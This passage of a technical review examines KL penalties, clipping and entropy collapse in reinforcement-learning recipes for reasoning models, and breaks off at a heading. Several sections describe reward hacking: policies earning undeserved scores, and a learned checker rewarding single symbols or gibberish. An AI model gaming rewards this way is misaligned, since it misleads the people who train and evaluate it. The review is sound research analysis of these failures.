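Developers used a KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) before they applied reinforcement learning to reasoning. The reward model in RLHF is trained on responses from the starting policy, so its scores are most reliable on similar text. As the policy moves away from the starting model, it may produce responses that score well without being good, and a penalty on KL from that model discourages this. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains the penalty this way before arguing that reasoning training can do without it.

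Lambert writes that when this failure occurs, training reward usually keeps climbing and the run seems healthy, while results on separate evaluations peak and then decline. The policy may have learned to write long, confident answers that the reward model scores highly but are no more helpful than before.

### True reward against KL

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when the decline begins. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the quantities needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and used most of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, with no KL penalty, and scored its responses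 with both reward models. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

With d as the square root of the KL from the initial policy, this formula fitted the gold reward:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The gold reward peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting level at $d=e^{a/b}$. Since KL is the square of d, a policy has lost all its gains in gold reward once its KL reaches e², or about 7.4, times the KL at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the peak came at a higher KL. Policy size mattered much less, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

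*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes methods that learn from preference data without training a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

KL was a useful warning sign in these experiments because the method and the reward model stayed the same, but it worked badly for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL is ln n − (n−1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL to achieve a similar improvement. They explain that a policy can change in ways that raise KL without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially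 with little KL. The second possibility is more worrying for inherited values.

Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty. Runs with different penalty coefficients followed the same curve of gold reward against KL, and a stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on that curve. The penalty therefore affected the gold reward much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

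DeepSeek later used early stopping directly. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1's second reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which responses get high scores they don't deserve.

### DAPO without the penalty

DAPO, an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training reasoning models, leaves out the KL term. The team used it to train the base model Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. RLHF is meant to align a model's behaviour without moving it far from the initial model, but *DAPO* argues that this restriction is unnecessary for a model learning to write long reasoning, which can move far from its starting point.

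The team separately chose a rule-based reward so that the policy couldn't exploit a reward model. A correct answer receives 1 and any other answer receives −1. To make checking reliable, they used a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number. For example, one problem's answer changed from 11 − 2√6 to 19, the sum of the three numbers in that expression (11 + 2 + 6).

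This reasoning supports removing the KL penalty if the only aim is accuracy, because the penalty may prevent changes the policy needs. But it doesn't show that all the drift is necessary, since a policy can drift much further than its gain in accuracy requires.

Some of the behaviour that seems new after training may also have been present in the base model. The DAPO team saw almost no checking or reconsidering of earlier steps at the start of training and describes these behaviours as entirely new modes of reasoning. But Liu and colleagues sampled answers to 500 mathematics questions from several base models and found self-reflection in nearly all of the models. DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, already wrote passages such as "Wait, I'm overthinking." Training could therefore make such passages more common without introducing them. However, Liu and colleagues didn't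 test the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

#### Clip-higher

DAPO drops the KL penalty but still limits each update through clipping, and it attributes the entropy collapse in its first runs partly to the upper clipping limit. With ε at 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 has a nominal limit of 0.012 in a round, while a token with probability 0.9 has a nominal limit of 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability. Common tokens can therefore become nearly certain while rare ones rise slowly. The tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, which fits this explanation.

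The remedy, called clip-higher, sets the upper ε to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. A token that starts at 0.01 and rises by the maximum factor each round then reaches 0.38 in about 15 rounds instead of 20. The team left the lower ε unchanged because raising it would let training push the probabilities of some tokens to zero. With clip-higher, entropy stayed higher and the samples were more varied. In later runs, the team found that results were better when entropy rose slowly.

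Clip-higher makes it easier for rare tokens to become common, so it can move the policy further from the base model while keeping entropy from falling. Sustained entropy in a DAPO run therefore does not show that the policy has stayed close to the base model.

#### The ablation

The DAPO team added its techniques one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaging over 32 attempts at each problem:

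| Configuration | Accuracy (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO baseline | 30 | |
| With overlong filtering | 36 | 6 |
| With clip-higher | 38 | 2 |
| With soft overlong punishment | 41 | 3 |
| With token-level loss | 42 | 1 |
| With dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 | 8 |

Overlong filtering ignores responses that hit the length limit, so that training doesn't penalize sound reasoning for being unfinished. Soft overlong punishment instead lowers the reward gradually, with a deduction that rises from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480. Token-level loss gives every token in a group equal weight, which increases the influence of long responses. Dynamic sampling replaces questions that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong, since their responses have zero advantage.

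No row in *DAPO*'s table isolates the removal of the KL penalty. The paper also doesn't specify whether the GRPO baseline included the term, so the 20-point gain doesn't show how much removal contributed. The individual gains also depend on the order in which the techniques were added, because each row includes all the techniques above it. Clip-higher added two points after overlong filtering but might have added more or less on its own.

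The best outside comparison for DAPO is DeepSeek's run on the same Qwen base model, which reached 47%. DAPO reached 50% in half as many steps. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the DeepSeek run used a β of 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps. A KL penalty this weak doesn't rule out a strong result, but the two recipes differ in too many other ways to attribute the three-point gap to the penalty.

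### Does a checkable reward make the penalty unnecessary?

Liu and colleagues link dropping the penalty to using a rule-based reward more explicitly than the DAPO team does. They argue that the penalty serves to keep the policy where a learned reward model is accurate, so it isn't needed with a rule that is equally accurate everywhere. They add that dropping the reference model saves memory and computation, and they cite earlier work suggesting that it may improve performance. Their recipe, Dr. GRPO, also removes two normalisation steps from GRPO, which they found biased training towards longer wrong answers and gave extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO reached 43.3% on AIME 2024. They set β to zero throughout, so their results don't compare training with and without the penalty.

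Some experimental evidence supports using rule-based checkers to assign rewards. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared ways of checking mathematical answers during reinforcement learning. At each checkpoint, the researchers sampled responses to 1,000 training questions and used GPT-4o to judge whether the rewards were deserved. After about 450 iterations, rewards from a small language model trained as a checker diverged sharply from GPT-4o's judgements. The policy had learned to earn rewards with a single symbol or gibberish, and training eventually collapsed. Neither the rule-based checker nor the same language model without checker training showed this instability.

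*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), another open recipe that starts from a base model, gives a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the reference answer and 0 for any other. The paper reports that more complicated rewards were unnecessary and left room for reward hacking.

A reliable checker removes the original reason for the KL penalty, which was to guard against false rewards, but only on the questions it checks. It gives the same reward for a correct sum even if training on mathematics has changed how the model would answer a question about immigration or respond to a dangerous request. The use of rule-based rewards therefore justifies dropping the penalty as a guard against false rewards, but doesn't show whether the penalty had also been preserving other behaviour as a side effect.

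Limited memory is sometimes the only reason a recipe drops the KL penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for science and mathematics, leaves out the reference model because its developers couldn't fit both that model and the policy in the memory of two H100 graphics processors. For a 32-billion-parameter model, leaving out the frozen reference copy saves 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

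### Keeping a weak penalty

DeepSeek kept the penalty for R1-Zero, which also started from a base model and used rule-based rewards, but moved it out of the reward. In the usual RLHF version of PPO, the penalty is part of the reward for every token, so it adds up over the response. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that this may discourage long responses. At 0.05 nats per token and a β of 0.001, a 1,000-token response loses 0.05 from its total reward, while a 10,000-token response loses 0.5, which could be half the reward for a correct answer. GRPO puts the KL term directly in the training objective, so the response's reward doesn't fall as the response gets longer.

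In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA argue for keeping the KL penalty. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used DAPO's dynamic sampling and clip-higher, with a lower ε of 0.2 and an upper ε of 0.4, and a KL penalty with a β of only 0.0001.

ProRL argues that the case for removing the KL penalty often applies to base models. Its own training started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which could already write coherent reasoning, and the penalty still helped with stability and with sustaining entropy. This is plausible, because a base model has to change a great deal before it becomes a useful reasoner, while a fine-tuned model has more worth keeping.

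Some recipes don't fit this distinction, however. R1-Zero is one exception, and *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes another. Its developers trained a trillion-parameter base model and penalised KL from a frozen reference model. Because of small numerical differences, the program that generates responses and the program that updates the model assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, and these differences can build up until training collapses. The developers corrected the probability ratio for this mismatch and added the KL penalty as a further safeguard.

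NVIDIA directly compared GRPO with no KL penalty to GRPO with a β of 0.0001. Without the penalty, entropy fell sharply early in training and remained low. The penalty, clip-higher and an adaptive entropy bonus each reduced the fall, to varying degrees. The identity in the previous section explains the penalty's effect. KL equals cross-entropy minus entropy, so if cross-entropy stays the same, raising entropy lowers the KL. The comparison shows that the penalty can help maintain exploration in one small model, but it doesn't test whether the model keeps behaviour unrelated to its training tasks.

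A KL penalty can also be used to stabilise repeated updates on the same data. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch, with a penalty that measured KL from the recent policy that had generated the responses. Removing this penalty made GRPO collapse on tasks with a sparse reward at the end, and errors increased as training went on. Because these models had no pretrained model to stay close to, the result isn't evidence that a penalty towards one is necessary.

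### Resetting the reference model

As the policy moves away from a fixed reference model, the KL penalty grows and may come to dominate training. *Scaling Up RL* reports that updates then shrink and progress slows. When validation results got worse or stopped improving, NVIDIA replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's state, including its running averages from earlier updates. In one case, continuing the first run unchanged led to a sharp fall in scores on Codeforces programming problems, and a reset restored progress.

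The team cleared the optimiser state when it introduced the new reference model, so the results don't show how much of the recovery came from the new reference model. DeepSeek's fixed schedule amounts to a new reference model every 25 rounds of sampling.

Because the logged KL restarts from zero at each reset, it doesn't show the total drift, and adding up the KL from each stage doesn't recover it. Suppose a behaviour appears in 1% of the initial model's responses to some prompt, and training raises this to 10%, then 50%, then 90%, with a reset after each stage. Assume also that nothing else about the responses changes:

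| Stage | Change in frequency | Logged KL at the end of the stage | KL from the initial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 10% to 50% | 0.51 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 50% to 90% | 0.37 | 3.82 |

The logged KL never goes above 0.51 nats, and the three stages add up to 1.02, but the policy is 3.82 nats from the initial model. The log can also overstate the drift. If a fourth stage returned the behaviour to 1%, the log would show a further departure even though the policy was back where it started. A reader who doesn't know about the resets might mistake each fall to zero for a return towards the pretrained model.

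After the reference model is reset to the latest policy, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to that version, including any unwanted changes it has picked up. If an earlier training stage led the policy to stop refusing some requests, the new reference model won't refuse them either.

Laboratories could easily avoid the measurement problem by saving the original model, periodically using it to score a sample of the current policy's responses, and logging the result separately. This takes extra computation but doesn't require a KL penalty, so it would also work for DAPO. To learn about inherited values, laboratories would also have to choose prompts that involve those values.

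### The recipes compared

The published reasons and settings vary widely:

| Recipe | β | Reference model | Clipping and other controls | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001 | Latest policy, replaced every 400 steps | ε of 10 in R1's first stage | Balancing exploration and stability |
| *DAPO* | 0 | None | Lower ε 0.2, upper ε 0.28 | Long reasoning can move far from the initial model |
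| Liu and colleagues | 0 | None | Same ε in both directions | Rule-based rewards, lower cost, possibly better results |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001 | Recent policy, replaced when progress falters | Lower ε 0.2, upper ε 0.4; high sampling temperature | Stability and sustained entropy |
| *Aryabhata 2* | 0 | None | Higher upper limit | Too little GPU memory |
| *Ring-Zero* | Above 0 | Frozen | Ratio corrected for numerical mismatch | Stability |

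A higher sampling temperature makes the policy generate less probable tokens more often. NVIDIA set the temperature to 1.2, compared with 1 for R1-Zero, to get more varied responses, but found that a high temperature only delays entropy collapse.

The β values in the table aren't directly comparable. *DAPO* describes GRPO as averaging the KL term over the tokens in a response, while the formula in *Ring-Zero* sums it over every token of every response in the group. With the sum, the same β gives a long response a much larger KL term, unless another part of the calculation compensates.

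Developers also use KL simply to describe a run. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents training curves for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Reward rises, responses get longer and KL gradually increases. The developers interpret the rising KL as a stronger deviation from the reference policy, and the curves together as a sign of better specialised skills and response quality. The evidence for better quality comes from the reward curves, because an equally large deviation that was partly harmful would produce much the same KL curve.

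Closed laboratories disclose much less. In March 2025, *DAPO* criticized technical reports on existing reasoning models, including those from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Google DeepMind, for hiding their algorithms and key training recipes. DeepSeek's paper now includes its β, its reset schedule and R1's clipping range. Without such details, outsiders can't tell whether a closed model had a KL penalty or which model served as the reference. They also can't calculate the KL from the finished model's answers alone, because they need the probabilities that both that model and the reference model assign to the same text.

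In the table, developers keep the penalty for stable training and continued exploration, and drop it for better results or lower costs. None of these reasons is about preserving values. DAPO comes closest to a concern with preserving earlier behaviour when it describes RLHF as aligning behaviour without moving too far from the initial model, but it does so only to explain why reasoning training is different.

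After the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model again and ran a second reinforcement learning stage with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the safety reward model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and it scored the reasoning as well as the final answer. R1 may therefore refuse harmful requests because of this later training, regardless of how much of the base model's behavior survived.

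Even when developers keep the KL penalty, it applies only to the prompts they train on. NVIDIA's training set contained about 136,000 prompts: 40,000 in mathematics, 24,000 in code, 25,000 in science, 37,000 logic puzzles and 10,000 instruction-following tasks, such as writing an essay with exactly three paragraphs. The penalty limited changes in how the model handled these tasks, and it could have protected the model's refusals or political stances only if that effect carried over to other prompts.

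## Experiments on why entropy falls and what changes it

Without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, training gives a policy no direct incentive to stay uncertain. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how entropy changes in this setting in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained 11 base models from four families, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code. They set the KL coefficient β to 0 and the clipping range ε to 0.2, and skipped questions whose sampled responses were all right or all wrong.

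In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy on validation questions rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates produced 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. By update 800, both figures were above 90%.

### The fitted law

Cui and colleagues found that one curve with two coefficients described the relationship in each of their experiments:

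$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

Here R is validation accuracy and H is policy entropy. When entropy reaches zero, $e^H$ is 1, so the highest accuracy the formula allows is b − a. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, accuracy is 27% at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 38% at 0.1 nats and 40% at zero, so a run that has reached 0.1 nats can gain only two more points.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the curve was the same under three reinforcement learning algorithms. Its coefficients changed with the training data, and within the Qwen2.5 family they varied smoothly with model size. A curve fitted to only the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in code.

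The close fit doesn't show that falling entropy causes the gains. Both quantities change quickly early in a run and then level off, so a smooth curve could relate them even if the same updates drove both. Cui and colleagues restrict the law to runs without interventions to control entropy. They also say it may not be universal, because other groups saw different entropy patterns with other starting models or with training data from another policy.

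### Why rewarding a likely token lowers entropy

A language model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit and written z, and converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Cui and colleagues start from an approximation for the change in entropy at one position after a small update:

$$\Delta H\approx-\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\ \Delta z_a\big)$$

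The covariance is positive when the tokens that were already likely are the ones whose logits rise most. The basic policy-gradient method with learning rate η changes each logit by η π(a)A(a), where A is the advantage. Substituting this gives

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\ \pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

The three-token policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is small enough to update by hand. Suppose the first token earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.5, so without dividing by the standard deviation the advantages are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. With η at 1, the logits change by

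0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15 and 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.10.

Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its logit change gives 0.642, 0.258 and 0.181. Dividing these by their total, 1.081, gives the new policy. If the third token is rewarded instead, the advantages are −0.2, −0.2 and 0.8, and the logit changes are −0.10, −0.06 and 0.16.

| Policy | First token | Second token | Third token | Entropy |
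|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.030 |
| After rewarding the first token | 0.594 | 0.239 | 0.167 | 0.951 |
| After rewarding the third token | 0.467 | 0.291 | 0.242 | 1.058 |

Rewarding the most likely token takes probability from tokens that already had little, so entropy falls. Rewarding the least likely token evens out the probabilities, so entropy rises. In the first case, the covariance predicts a fall of 0.062, but entropy falls by 0.079. The approximation is more accurate for smaller steps. With η at 0.1, it predicts a fall of 0.0062, and the actual fall is 0.0063.

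Entropy falls during training if the responses a model already prefers tend to be the correct ones. Cui and colleagues checked this on Qwen2.5-7B by treating each whole response as a single choice. The covariance between a response's probability and its correctness was positive throughout the run and highest at the start, and its curve closely resembled that of the fall in entropy. It was also higher on easy questions, where the model's preferences are more reliable. A rapid early fall in entropy can therefore mean that the checker is rewarding responses the pretrained model already favoured.

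#### Token by token

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* derives a different approximation for individual tokens. Leaving out clipping and scaling factors, a token with probability π and advantage A changes entropy in proportion to

$$-A\,\pi(1-\pi)\,(\log\pi+H)$$

The sign flips when π equals $e^{-H}$, which is 0.36 for the three-token policy. Above that probability a token counts as likely, which gives four cases:

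| | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely token | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

On three Qwen models, this formula had correlations of about 0.4 with the measured changes in entropy, while Cui and colleagues' covariance estimate had almost none (at most 0.05). The paper attributes this to the covariance estimate treating every question in a batch as equally uncertain. This is a problem for methods that use the estimate to pick out single tokens, but it matters less for the match between average covariance and average entropy change.

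A correlation of 0.4 leaves much unexplained. Both derivations assume that each logit moves independently, but in a real network all the logits depend on shared parameters, so an update on one piece of text also changes the probabilities on others.

*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* adds up similar token-level estimates over a whole run. The total was strongly negative for the first 50 steps, when entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, and then the total also approached zero. To prevent this collapse, the paper reweights entropy-lowering and entropy-raising updates so that their estimated effects cancel. If the entropy-lowering updates in a batch add up to 3 units and the entropy-raising ones to 1, the method multiplies the first group by 0.5 and the second by 1.5, so each contributes 1.5.

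### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues first tried two standard ways to keep entropy up. An entropy bonus had little effect with a coefficient of 0.001 and made entropy explode at 0.01. At 0.005 it stabilised entropy but did not outperform the other runs. A penalty on KL from the reference model also stabilised entropy, but it made accuracy worse. A very weak KL penalty helped in NVIDIA's comparison, which may be because that comparison started from a model that could already reason.

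They then developed methods that act on very few tokens. Each token's score is the product of two deviations from the batch average, one for its log-probability and one for its advantage. In the first step of a Qwen2.5-7B run, the average score was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65.

Clip-Cov randomly selects tokens with scores between 1 and 5, totaling 0.02% of the batch, and excludes them from the update. KL-Cov selects the tokens with the highest scores, 0.2% of the batch for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for the 32-billion-parameter model, and applies a KL penalty to them. This penalty measures departure from the policy that generated the batch, so it doesn't hold the model near the base model.

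The team trained both sizes of Qwen2.5 on DAPO's mathematics problems and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks:

| Method | 7B average (%) | 32B average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The largest gains were on competition problems. With KL-Cov, the 32B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 21.8% to 36.8%. Cui and colleagues suggest that pretraining gave the larger model more potential, which it could explore once entropy stopped collapsing. When entropy had levelled off under plain GRPO, it was more than ten times higher under KL-Cov.

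Later comparisons were less favourable. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), Clip-Cov had the best average over five benchmarks among 3-billion-parameter models, and KL-Cov had the best among 7-billion-parameter ones. But the 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov run collapsed late in training, with accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark falling from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 as responses grew to the length limit. During the collapse, most updates had no differences in reward to learn from and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on, so the method could do little to reverse it.

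### Training settings that change entropy

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2026) varied the training settings one at a time in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO's problems with GRPO and no KL penalty. Accuracy in the table below is the average over five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 attempts at each question. Pass@64 is the share of questions the model answered correctly at least once. Before training, the model's average accuracy was 20.4%.

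| Run | Final entropy | Accuracy (%) | Pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only tokens without a positive advantage | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |
| Clip-higher (upper ε 0.28) | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 |
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |
| Plain GRPO (four updates per batch) | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
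| Entropy term added to the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5 | 71.0 |
| Lower ε raised to 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
| Only tokens without a negative advantage | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |

Final entropy differs by a factor of 60 between the first and last rows, while accuracy differs by 0.4 percentage points. Pass@64 is more closely related to entropy. Most of the low-entropy runs solved fewer questions in at least one of 64 attempts, as one would expect if entropy reflects how varied a model's attempts are. The accuracy and entropy figures are not exactly matched, because Jin and colleagues tested the checkpoint that scored best on AIME 2025 but recorded entropy at the end of training.

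#### Clipping

Clip-higher relaxes the upper clipping limit, which keeps entropy up by letting the probabilities of rare tokens in correct responses rise further. Relaxing the lower limit reduces entropy, because training can then push the probabilities of rare tokens in wrong responses further down. In experiments on mathematics problems in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing the upper limit entirely increased entropy, and removing the lower limit decreased it.

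Jin and colleagues raised the upper ε from 0.2 to 0.28 and kept the base model, questions and rewards the same. This left entropy 30 times higher at the end of training, and average accuracy was one percentage point lower.

#### Repeated updates on one batch

When developers make several updates from one batch of responses, every update after the first is off-policy. Jin and colleagues found that going from one update per batch to four reduced final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018. Training reward went up, but average test accuracy rose by less than a point and Pass@64 fell by three points. With clip-higher, the extra updates instead made entropy rise faster.

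*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse* seems to disagree. It found nearly identical entropy curves with eight updates per batch and with one. However, the paper lists a learning rate almost three times higher for its single-update methods, and the larger steps could make up for the smaller number of updates. If so, the disagreement shows how strongly entropy depends on optimiser settings.

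#### Training data

Jin and colleagues varied the diversity of the training data by grouping the 17,000 questions into 1,000 clusters of similar questions. They trained on the largest clusters and, for comparison, on random subsets of the same size. Final entropy was 0.118 with all the questions, 0.029 with 616 random ones and 0.024 with 616 from the largest clusters. The clustered questions gave lower entropy than the random ones at four of the five subset sizes, but the differences were small compared with the effect of the number of questions.

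Training on the 616 clustered questions gave an average accuracy of 45.1%, a point higher than training on the full set, with about a fifth of the entropy. The random subset of the same size reached 41.2%.

#### Numerical precision

Numerical precision may affect entropy too. The small mismatch that Ring-Zero's developers corrected for could also wrongly push tokens past a clipping limit. The upper and lower limits have opposite effects on entropy, so it's unclear from theory whether such errors would raise or lower it. Repeating a run at two levels of precision, with the same data and random seeds, would isolate the effect.

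### Rewarded and penalised tokens

Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. A policy mostly samples tokens that are already likely, so rewarding them concentrates the probabilities further, while penalising them spreads the probabilities out. Training on only positive advantages produced the lowest entropy in the table and training on only negative ones produced the highest, which supports this conclusion. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions* ran the same kind of test with the same outcome.

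*Clip-Low Increases Entropy* instead attributes the fall in entropy to the suppression of incorrect reasoning, and notes that training with random rewards doesn't have this effect. According to the four cases above, penalising unlikely tokens does lower entropy, so both processes can operate in the same run. Jin and colleagues' experiment suggests that the reward side has the larger total effect.

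The scores used by Clip-Cov and KL-Cov suggest that these methods may work mostly by keeping the probabilities of rare tokens in wrong responses from being driven to zero, rather than by restraining likely tokens in correct responses, as the usual account holds. With eight responses per question and right-or-wrong rewards, an advantage can't exceed about 2.65 in size. If the average log-probability in a batch is −0.4 and the average advantage is zero, a token that is already certain scores at most 0.4 × 2.65, or 1.06. But a token with probability 0.05 in the only wrong response of the eight scores (−3.0 + 0.4) × (−2.65), or about 6.9. The very high scores that Cui and colleagues report therefore probably belong to rare tokens in wrong responses.

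Precise targeting may not be necessary. Jin and colleagues tried ignoring a small random selection of tokens with positive advantages. Average accuracy was 44.9%, about the same as with Clip-Cov, though entropy ended lower, at 0.058.

The same paper also introduces a method that adjusts the weight of all positive-advantage tokens during training. The weight decreases by 0.05 when entropy is below a target of 0.2 and increases by 0.05 otherwise. This kept entropy near the target and gave the best average accuracy measured, 45.7%, which was only 0.7 points higher than plain GRPO.

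### Overconfidence and unrelated prompts

A well-calibrated model is confident when it is likely to be right. Jin and colleagues tested this in a limited way by comparing the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect responses. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave correct responses higher probabilities than incorrect ones. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap, so the model's confidence became a weaker indicator of correctness.

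The researchers then added a bonus for high entropy, which reduced the overconfidence, and in other runs a bonus for low entropy, which made it worse. Across four settings, the more entropy had collapsed, the more overconfident the model was. Because the researchers controlled the bonus, this is stronger evidence than a correlation within one run, although they tested only four settings on one model. For users, a collapsed model's certainty is a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

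The same team measured entropy on the prompts, meaning the model's uncertainty about each next token of the question text. During training on mathematics, this entropy fell on AIME 2024 questions and, by a smaller proportion, on prompts from IF-Eval, a test of following explicit instructions. Mathematics training therefore affected text that wasn't about mathematics, but entropy logged only on the training questions would have overstated the change on that text. Neither measurement shows what the model became more certain of.

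### Does the law hold when entropy is held up?

Jin and colleagues used an adaptive entropy bonus to test whether a policy can become more accurate while keeping its original entropy. Before training, they measured the model's entropy on 1,000 training prompts and set the result, 0.366 nats, as the target. The bonus applied only when entropy was below the target, and its coefficient grew for as long as entropy stayed below it.

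Entropy dipped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 10.0% to 34.0%, compared with 31.4% under plain GRPO. The fitted law can't explain this result. Entropy ended at 0.309 in this run and at 0.018 under plain GRPO. If the formula described both runs with the same coefficients, the smaller fall in entropy would have produced only 19% of plain GRPO's gain, or about 4 percentage points instead of the actual 24.

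One of Cui and colleagues' own methods, KL-Cov, also departs from the curve, since it improved accuracy while keeping entropy high. They report no relationship between performance and the entropy level their interventions produced. The law therefore summarizes runs without entropy control well, but its ceiling isn't fixed by the base model and the data.

High entropy isn't sufficient for good results either. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning runs, one run had plenty of entropy but erratic accuracy, while low entropy sometimes accompanied productive sharpening. It recommends reading entropy together with validation scores. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its 7-billion-parameter model still scored 71.0% on MATH500, against 77.2% for the best method.

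The relationship between entropy and accuracy also depends on the task. Jin and colleagues found a rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy of 0.42 for AIME 2024, −0.13 for another mathematics competition and −0.89 for LiveCodeBench, a programming test. With plain GRPO, 12.4% of the programming attempts succeeded, about twice the rate of the run with the adaptive bonus. This may be because the team sampled responses at a temperature of 1, so a less certain model would more often pick a wrong token and break a program.

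### What entropy reflects

Clipping limits, the number of updates per batch and the choice of questions all changed entropy substantially in these experiments, often with little effect on average accuracy in mathematics. A model that finishes training at an entropy of 0.02 nats has not necessarily moved further from its base model than one that finishes at 0.5, because the difference may come from clipping with an upper ε of 0.2 instead of 0.28. Entropy mainly reflects the training setup and how varied the policy's attempts still are.

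A model can lose earlier abilities even when its entropy stays high. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B satisfied 80.5% of IF-Eval prompts at least once in 64 attempts. This fell to 70.4% after plain GRPO and to 62.1% after the run without positive advantages, even though that run ended with more than twice the model's original entropy.

None of these experiments measured political stances or refusals, so a link between entropy and inherited values remains possible. To test for one, researchers could train policies from the same base model to the same accuracy but different entropies, with several random seeds for each. They would compare what the policies and the base model recommend and refuse on unrelated prompts. Differences between high-entropy and low-entropy policies would have to be larger than differences between seeds. Researchers would also need to reach the same entropy in different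 ways, for example by adjusting clipping in some runs and the number of updates in others. If changes in stance depended on the method and not the resulting entropy, entropy would not be a useful indicator of them.

Entropy on questions about values would fall by the same amount whether a model whose answers were split on a policy came to always support it or always oppose it, so logging entropy would not replace this comparison.

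## Comparisons of trained models with their base models

A training log averages over all the tokens in a batch. Researchers who have both the base model and the finished policy can compare them in more detail, either token by token or by checking which questions each can solve. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) compares them token by token, mainly on Qwen2.5-32B, the base model that the DAPO team used. It studies one policy trained with DAPO and another trained with SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe that uses GRPO.

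Each policy generated 32 solutions to every AIME problem. The researchers then ran the same text through the base model and compared the two models' next-token probabilities at every position. Because both models had the same preceding text, the comparison shows where their predictions differ but doesn't measure how far their own solutions would diverge.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence

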